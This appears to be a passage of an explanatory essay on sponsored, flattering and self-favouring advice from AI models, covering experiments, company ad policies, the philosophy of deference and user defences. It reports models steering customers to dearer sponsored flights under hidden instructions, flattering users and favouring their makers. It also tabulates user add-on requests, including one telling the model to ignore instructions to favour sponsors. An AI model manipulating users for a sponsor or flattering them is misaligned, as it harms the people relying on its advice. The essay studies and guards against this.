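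Operators can't assume that a better instruction will solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. Maier and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction reduced GPT-4o's rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, though a short request from the user could almost eliminate them.

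### Which assistants carry advertising

The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions in these experiments, so the results show what assistants could do but don't establish what commercial assistants do now. The companies that sell advertising in assistants say they keep ads separate from the answers.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, the company said that ads would appear below the answer, be clearly labeled and not influence the answer. It also promised to keep them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October, ads had reached or were about to reach users in 89 countries. They appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI repeated its promise that month when it announced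 ads beside the images ChatGPT generates, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

Google began testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service, in the United States in May 2025. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced ads in ten more countries and on follow-up questions in the United States. Google promises to label the ads clearly to distinguish them from ordinary recommendations.

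In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links and no advertiser influence on its answers. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude will stay ad-free, rejecting sponsored responses in AI chats*, describes the company's reasoning. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can look into causes such as stress, while one that depends on ads has a reason to consider whether the moment is "an opportunity to make a transaction". Anthropic added that even ads beside a conversation would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend chatting. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it was using the absence of ads to compete with ChatGPT.

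If OpenAI keeps its promise, a ChatGPT ad is more like the neutral listing in the book experiments than the persuasive chatbot. It may have even less influence, because it appears outside the answer. Google says sponsored product listings in AI Mode get more clicks than unsponsored ones, but its advertisers can choose which questions their listings appear beside, whereas Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random.

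The distinction may not last. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. Google plans sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. A labelled agent that speaks for a seller would be much closer to the version of the book experiment in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book.

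Companies can also change their policies. In March 2026, Google said that AI Mode would stay free of ads for people who connected their personal apps to it, but that it expected ads eventually. It has now started testing them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes Google as saying it won't base ads directly on people's Gmail inboxes or photo libraries, but may use summaries and inferences drawn from connected apps. This matters because connecting a book to the reader's tastes was one of the tactics associated with successful persuasion. MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) points out that Anthropic said only that it would be open about its reasons if it ever reconsidered staying ad-free. In November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out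 ads, but that its stock-market listing and large financial commitments could put pressure on that position.

A user can't tell from a single conversation whether ads influence the answers. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from free accounts, which carry ads, and from paid accounts, which don't, and compare how often the answers mention advertisers. They would need to use the same model for both, since different models could mention advertisers at different rates even if ads had no influence.

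### Flattery as biased advice

A developer can profit from biased advice even if no advertiser is paying. People who enjoy talking to an assistant are more likely to come back and perhaps to subscribe, so the developer may gain if the assistant tells them their plans are good.

Flattery makes approval less informative. Suppose that 30% of the business plans people bring to an adviser are sound. A frank adviser approves 80% of the sound plans and 20% of the others, so an approved plan has a 63% chance of being sound (0.24 / 0.38). A flattering adviser approves 95% of the sound plans and 85% of the others, so approval raises the chance from 30% to only 32% (0.285 / 0.88). Someone who trusts the flatterer as much as the frank adviser will be far too confident in the approved plans.

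People don't always notice or object when a chatbot manipulates them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people to compare a neutral chatbot reply with a manipulative one in each of eleven conversations. Participants readily objected when the chatbot pretended to be an authority, pushed a commercial agenda or agreed with a user without basis. They were more likely to miss flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or to accept them as normal, especially when they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgment. Some preferred the manipulative reply because they found it comforting or convenient.

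The study is small, and participants judged prepared conversations instead of seeking advice for themselves. It can't show how often assistants flatter people or how often flattery leads to bad decisions. The UK trial doesn't establish this either, because it found only a correlation between flattery and following advice.

There is better evidence about where flattery comes from. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them less reliable and more likely to agree with users, particularly when users expressed vulnerability. A developer could therefore produce a flattering adviser just by trying to make a pleasant one, without any plan to exploit users. If users enjoy the flattery, the developer has less incentive to remove it.

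### Favouring the maker

A developer also gains if its model recommends the developer's own products. Two studies have found that models tend to favour their makers, though neither tested product advice.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used word-association tasks in which models matched positive and negative words with names. The models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. When the researchers told some models that they were a different model, the preference followed the false identity. This is evidence against the idea that developers had built in a fixed loyalty to their own brands. It also suggests that a company that builds a service on another company's model could change whom the model favours by giving it a new name.

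*Value Leakage* (2026) measured something closer to advice. The researchers showed models a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) and asked for the probability that language models like today's would lead to such a system by 2035. They varied which company the post tagged. A model that favours its maker should give a higher probability when the post tags that company than when it tags a competitor. The study reports such a bias, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite, giving a probability about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. The direction of the bias depends on the model and can't be inferred from its maker alone.

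Neither result shows that an assistant would recommend its maker's subscription to someone who would be better off with a rival's. Researchers could test this by describing a user's needs and budget to several assistants, asking which service to buy, and then repeating the question with the company names swapped but the prices and features unchanged. If an assistant recommended whichever service carried its maker's name, its advice would be biased in its maker's favour.

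### Preferences nobody paid for

Models can also be biased in ways that serve neither a sponsor nor the developer. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found strong biases towards particular consumer brands and attributes them to what the models learned about those brands in training. When products differed only in brand, the models recommended the favoured brand almost every time. When the products also differed in quality, this dominance disappeared, and product details explained 82% of the variation in recommendations.

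This bias does users little harm when it decides the recommendation only between equally good products. It can badly hurt a new company whose product is as good as a famous one but almost never gets recommended. It may also hurt users when an assistant knows too little about two products to tell them apart, because the assistant could then recommend the better-known brand even if it is worse.

The flight experiments revealed other acquired tendencies. All the models received the same request to favour sponsors, but some complied about three times as often as others, so the difference must come from the models themselves. On average, they also recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, although nobody had asked them to treat the two groups differently. Richer customers can more easily afford the higher fare, but they still get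 nothing for the extra money.

These are biases, and calling them aims would overstate the evidence. A model with its own aim would steer different users towards the same outcome, and would presumably find new ways to do so when the obvious recommendation was unavailable. None of these studies observed that. There is therefore very little evidence that models give advice that serves aims they have acquired, and most of it consists of brand preferences and small shifts in forecasts.

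Such an aim would also be harder to detect than a sponsor's. Salvi and colleagues could measure the chatbot's influence because they had randomly chosen which books to sponsor and knew which choices to count. An acquired aim involves no contract to disclose or payment to trace, and even the developer may not know which recommendations to check.

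## How much weight to give an AI recommendation

A traveller reading an AI assistant's recommendation usually can't tell whether a sponsor, the developer or an accident of training has shaped it, but she still has to decide how much to rely on it. Philosophers have debated an easier version of this problem, in which the adviser is honest and knows more than the person being advised. They disagree about whether that person should let the advice replace her own reasons or treat it as one reason among them.

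### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

The case for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose argument Lackey (2018) quotes and then rejects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose a driver makes more mistakes about repairs than her mechanic does. If she makes up her own mind first and then gives the mechanic's view some extra weight, she will sometimes side with the mechanic and sometimes not. She makes mistakes at the mechanic's rate when she sides with the mechanic, but at her own, higher rate when she doesn't. Raz concludes that she can match the mechanic's accuracy only by following the mechanic's advice every time.

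The earlier repair example, in which the driver is right 70% of the time and the mechanic 80%, shows this. The driver is right 80% of the time if she always defers to the mechanic, but only 75% if she defers in half of their disagreements.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's argument to belief. On this view, an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons. The person still has those reasons in mind, but they no longer count towards her conclusion, much as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the fine. Zagzebski cites experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red, and it flashes green 75% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time, while people choose green only about 75% of the time and are right in about 63% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²).

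Lackey objects that someone can always follow an authority without setting any reasons aside. The driver could treat the mechanic's opinion as evidence so strong that it always outweighs her own. She could also do better than always following it, for instance by making an exception when she is certain that the mechanic is wrong. Suppose her 70% accuracy is an average. In three eighths of cases she recognises the fault and is right 95% of the time, and in the rest she is right 55% of the time. If she trusts herself when she recognises the fault and otherwise follows the mechanic, who is right 80% of the time, she is right in about 86% of cases (0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.80).

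This works only if her confidence is well founded. If she were right 75% of the time when she thought she recognised the fault, the same policy would make her right 78% of the time overall, and she would do better to defer every time. Some of the pension savers described earlier had this problem, because they wrongly believed their own portfolio beat the recommended one.

The two sides also disagree about absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She argues that the patient is surer that this is dangerous than that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor loses that status. Lackey replies that the patient can notice the absurdity only by weighing the prescription against what she already knows.

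In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower view, that an expert's word replaces only the layperson's reasons that come from the expert's field. He describes a logic student who thinks an argument is clearly invalid. His instructor tells him it is valid but has no time to explain why. The student should believe her, because his impression, however strong, comes from a skill at which she is better. But a patient can reject some absurd prescriptions for reasons outside medicine.

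Both views have problems when the adviser may have hidden interests. Raz assumes that the advisee can pick out a range of questions on which the authority is more often right. But an assistant might give excellent advice about visas and poor advice about flights that pay a commission, so its record on visas wouldn't justify deferring to it about flights. Raz also assumes that the advisee has no other relevant information, but a traveller can see the fares. Zagzebski's answer about the pills won't protect the traveller either, because sponsored advice is rarely absurd. Even a flight that costs twice as much as another looks like one somebody might sensibly prefer.

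On Grundmann's version, the traveller can still consider that an airline pays the booking site, because that is a fact about the adviser, not about flights. But she presumably has to ignore her own impression that the flight is a bad choice. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) argues that predatory experts are a problem even for modified forms of replacement. Hexsel replies that people can accept a limited form, which lets them disagree with an authority in only a few kinds of case, without becoming defenceless against predatory authorities.

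Weighing advice works better when the adviser may be unreliable, because the traveller can consider the fare, the commission and her own experience together. But it protects her only if she has other evidence to weigh the advice against. Lackey compares experts to witnesses at a trial, whose testimony jurors weigh with the other evidence. Jurors often also hear from an expert for the other side, unlike someone alone with a chatbot.

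Lackey also suggests that people who can't judge an expert's reliability can look at how clearly the expert explains and how well they listen. These are poor signs of honesty in a chatbot. The persuasive chatbot in the book experiment often connected books to the reader's tastes, and did so far more often for sponsored books.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a user must choose between two options, one of them sponsored, and each is equally likely to be better for her. An honest adviser would recommend the better option 80% of the time, whichever it was. But there is a 30% chance that the system will recommend the sponsored option regardless of merit.

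If the sponsored option is better, the system recommends it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If the other option is better, the system still recommends the sponsored one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. So

chance that a recommendation of the sponsored option is right = 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.44) = 0.86 / 1.30 = 0.66

The system recommends the unsponsored option only when it is advising honestly, so that recommendation is right with probability 0.80. A user who can't tell which option is sponsored should expect any recommendation to be right with probability 0.71, the average for the two options, weighted by how often the system recommends each.

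If a wrong choice costs $100, a conclusive check is worth up to $34 when the system recommends the sponsored option, $20 when it recommends the other option, and $29 when the user doesn't know which option is sponsored. The table gives the average cost of each decision, including any checks.

| Policy | Check costs $10 | Check costs $25 | Check costs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the system and pick at random | $50 | $50 | $50 |
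| Ignore the system and check every time | $10 | $25 | $40 |
| Follow every recommendation | $29 | $29 | $29 |
| Check only recommendations of the sponsored option | $13.50 | $23.25 | $33 |

A user who always defers pays too much when checking costs $10 or $25, and one who distrusts everything and does her own research pays too much when checking costs $25 or $40. Distrust does the most harm when a user can't check at all, because she rejects advice that is right 71% of the time and has to guess.

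Knowing which option is sponsored helps her only if a check costs between $20 and $34. If a check costs less, she should check every recommendation, and if it costs more, she should check none. Even within that range, the knowledge saves her at most about $3 per decision.

A user who has her own opinion can also do better than always following the system, even without checking its recommendations. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and her mistakes are independent of the system's. When the system recommends the sponsored option and she disagrees, it is right only 46% of the time, so she should keep her own choice. When it recommends the other option and she disagrees, it is right 63% of the time, so she should follow the recommendation.

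These figures apply only if the user knows how often the system pushes the sponsored option, which she usually won't. If the system pushes it with probability p, a recommendation of the sponsored option is right with probability (0.8 + 0.2p) / (1 + p), which falls from 0.80 when the system never pushes it to 0.50 when it always does. So even if she doesn't know p, checking such a recommendation is worth between $20 and $50.

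The example also assumes that sponsored options are as good as the others on average. If they were better only 20% of the time, a recommendation of the sponsored option would be right 33% of the time, and she should choose the other one. The flight experiments, in which the sponsored fare was about twice as high, were probably closer to this case.

### Seeing the evidence before the AI's verdict

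People can rarely check advice conclusively when making real choices, so they need easier ways to guard against bad advice. A measure that just makes them follow all advice less often will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so both effects matter.

One simple precaution is to look at the evidence before reading an AI system's interpretation of it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions* with the AI summaries that Amazon shows above customer reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after an AI summary and after four customer reviews. Half saw the summaries first and half the reviews. The researchers prepared favourable and unfavourable versions of each summary, both covering the same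 features, and combined them with favourable or unfavourable reviews.

The study's estimates imply that a summary moved people's opinion of a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

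Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in about 28%. Someone who thinks she is ignoring the AI's verdict may therefore still be following it, and warning her to be more sceptical may do little if she thinks she already is.

The products had no correct rating, so the experiment measured how much advice influenced people, not whether they relied on right or wrong advice. Reading the reviews first should protect people from a misleading summary, but it would also weaken the influence of an accurate one. A fair summary of several hundred reviews is better evidence than any four of them, so a shopper who lets four angry customers outweigh it is making a mistake. The experiment also can't show whether committing to an answer first helps,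 because everyone rated the product before seeing either source.

### Asking for a comparison

Users can also change what they ask for. Maier and colleagues tried this in the flight-booking test described earlier, in which the model chooses between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one. They added one of four requests to the customer's message, each no longer than thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process). The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

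| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Stop working for the site and advise me independently | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

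Asking for a table cut the rate to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models and to 8% in the other, a small IBM model. Asking the model to be independent was much less effective. Some models seem to have treated this as a change of character and kept favouring the sponsors.

Maier and colleagues credit the neutral table, in which price stands out, with reducing sponsored recommendations. But the request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked almost as well without a table in the open-weight models. The table may have mattered more for GPT-4o, which still recommended the sponsored flight 13% of the time when told only to choose the cheapest, but never when it had to make a table first. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask for a table without mentioning price.

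The test suited this approach because the customer's message already listed both flights and their fares. An assistant that does its own search chooses which flights go into the table, and could leave out a cheaper one. The approach is even harder to apply to books, because the cheapest isn't usually the best and a model can slant its description of the plot. The request could also cause underreliance. A traveller who asks for the cheapest acceptable flight will miss a more expensive one that suits her better, whether or not it is sponsored.

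Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products such as payday loans, because they think someone in financial distress can't shop around. They didn't test the comparison request here, so it might have helped. But a neutral table of payday lenders would still leave out the option of not taking a payday loan, which may be the best one. The researchers think only safety training can solve this problem, so developers would have to do it.

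### Consulting a second source

In their review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the few measures that helped people rely on the advice appropriately. Second opinions are easier to use when people weigh a recommendation with their other reasons than when they let it replace those reasons. Lackey points out that someone who lets an authority's word replace all her other reasons has no obvious way to choose between two authorities who disagree.

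Suppose the user in the example can consult a second adviser who has no sponsor, is also right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes. If the system recommends the sponsored option, she should follow the second adviser whenever the two disagree. This raises her chance of being right from 66% to 80%, so the second opinion is worth about $14. If the system recommends the other option, a second opinion is worth nothing, because the two advisers are then equally reliable and, when they disagree, she has an even chance of being right whichever one she follows.

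The user learns nothing by asking the same assistant again if it gives the same answer for the same reasons. Agreement from an independent adviser would raise the probability that the sponsored option is better from 66% to 89%, but agreement from a perfect copy of the first assistant leaves it at 66%. Real assistants don't always repeat themselves, but the same hidden instructions will tend to bias a second answer in the same direction.

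Asking the same model through a service without sponsors helps more. There, the model is not instructed to favour the sponsored option, so its answer can reveal that the first one was a push. But it still makes the same honest mistakes, so its agreement raises the probability to only 80%. It also keeps any biases from training, such as one towards famous brands. Even models from different developers may make the same mistake if they search the web and find the same planted review sites. A source that gets its information in another way, such as a friend who has used the product, is more likely to be independent.

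### Systems that sometimes decline to advise

An AI system could also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the person's first judgment, and that experts spend time resolving each contradiction. They argue that a system should give advice only when the likely improvement is worth that time. In their simulations, systems that did this and adapted to the individual expert added more value than systems that always gave advice.

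Withholding doubtful advice helps only if people would do better on their own. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on the easier half of a set of questions and 65% on the harder half, so that someone who always follows its advice scores 80%. If the system gives no advice on the harder half, the same person will score 82.5% overall if they get 70% of those questions right alone, but only 75% if they get 55% right.

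*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to such a system. The analysis covers 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group's system advised on every decision. The other group's system displayed "No advice available" twice between the third and sixth decisions. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to compare the groups.

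Among the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their financial skills most highly, 53.3% of those with the selective system accepted the later advice, compared with 38.2% of those with the system that always advised. Among everyone else, the selective system seemed to reduce acceptance from 73.4% to 68.1%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The selective system seems to have stopped confident people from losing patience with the advice. Before the first silence, confident participants whose own answer was wrong accepted advice at similar rates in both groups (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance was 67% with the selective system but had fallen to 41% with the other one. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that evaluating constant advice is tiring. Confident participants did report less mental effort with the selective system, but the researchers estimate that this accounts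 for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point difference.

The advice in this experiment was always sound, so it tested only underreliance. The researchers also chose at random when the system would stay silent, although they had told participants that it advised when its input would be beneficial. A system that stayed silent when it was likely to be wrong should also reduce overreliance, by removing some of the wrong advice. Receiving advice would then be a better sign that the advice was reliable, unlike in the film experiments. But abstention doesn't address conflicts of interest, because a system instructed to push a sponsored option can still recommend it.

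### Explanations, reflection and rewards for accuracy

Developers often have a system explain its advice to reduce overreliance, but studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis often found that explanations increased it, even though people can check an explanation for mistakes. This also happened in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, where plausible explanations made wrong verdicts more persuasive. In the review, explanations that gave similar examples or listed the features behind a recommendation had no effect on appropriate reliance.

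An explanation can help people accept correct advice for the same reason, so it may reduce underreliance while increasing overreliance. It helps most when a wrong recommendation would come with a visibly bad explanation. Users can't count on that with language models, which can write a good case for either side, as ChatGPT did for the fact-checking experiment.

The evidence on showing a system's uncertainty is mixed. Raees and Papangelis report no effect, but Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that people relied less on wrong answers when the system expressed doubt in the first person. A phrase like "I'm not sure, but" may be easier to act on than a percentage.

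Measures that make people think before accepting an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing, have a better record. For example, an interface might require people to give their own answer first, or make them wait before showing the AI's. The review lists such measures among those that improved appropriate reliance. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Explanations may therefore be useful when something makes people examine them.

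These results come mostly from people with little at stake. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI system. Forcing users to reflect on every recommendation could also increase underreliance over time. The abstention experiment suggests that confident users tire of evaluating advice, and if they do, they may start to ignore it altogether. It would make more sense to require reflection only for high-stakes decisions or recommendations that pay somebody a commission.

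People may also reflect without prompting if they have enough to gain. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when an error would be embarrassing, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. This is consistent with the worked example, in which a check worth $34 when a mistake costs $100 is worth only 34 cents when the mistake costs $1. But a reward can't help people find errors if they have no way to check for them. Payment for accuracy made only a modest difference in the film experiments, where participants had little to check the AI's answers against. Payment combined with immediate feedback worked better in the puzzle experiments, reducing both overreliance and underreliance.

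### Who has to act

A careful user can take some of these measures alone, but others are outside the user's control. The table combines the experimental results with the likely side effects discussed above.

| Measure | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence before the AI's verdict | Probably reduces it | May increase it | The user, or the developer who lays out the page |
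| Asking for a comparison | Almost stopped models recommending the dearer sponsored flight, but nobody has tested it with real users | May increase it if the dearer option is better | The user, or a developer who makes comparisons the default |
| Consulting an independent source | Reduces it if the sources make different mistakes | Reduces it if the second source confirms right advice | The user, or a regulator where people can't find or afford one |
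| Abstention | Should reduce it if the system knows when it is likely to be wrong | Reduced it among confident users and may increase it among others | The developer |
| Explanations alone | Often increase it | May reduce it | The developer |
| Forced reflection | Reduces it | May increase it if people tire of the effort | The developer, or a user who makes it a habit |
| Payment with feedback | Reduces it | Slightly reduces it | Employers and others who set the task |

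Users can't do much about a system's hidden instructions. In the worked example, a system that stopped pushing the sponsored option would be right 80% of the time instead of 71%, which is worth $9 per decision to someone who simply follows it. A label identifying the sponsored option would be worth at most about $3 per decision, and that much only to someone who used it perfectly. "Sponsored" labels did little to change people's choices in the book experiment, so the label's real benefit may be smaller.

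The developer or the company running the assistant could remove the bias, but either may profit from keeping it. A regulator could require the company to run a large sample of requests twice, with and without the instructions about sponsors, and report how often the recommendation changed. This would expose a bias even if each recommendation looked reasonable on its own. The comparison would miss preferences the model acquired in training, because they would affect both runs equally. To find those, the regulator would also have to swap the companies' names, as in the test of self-preference proposed earlier.
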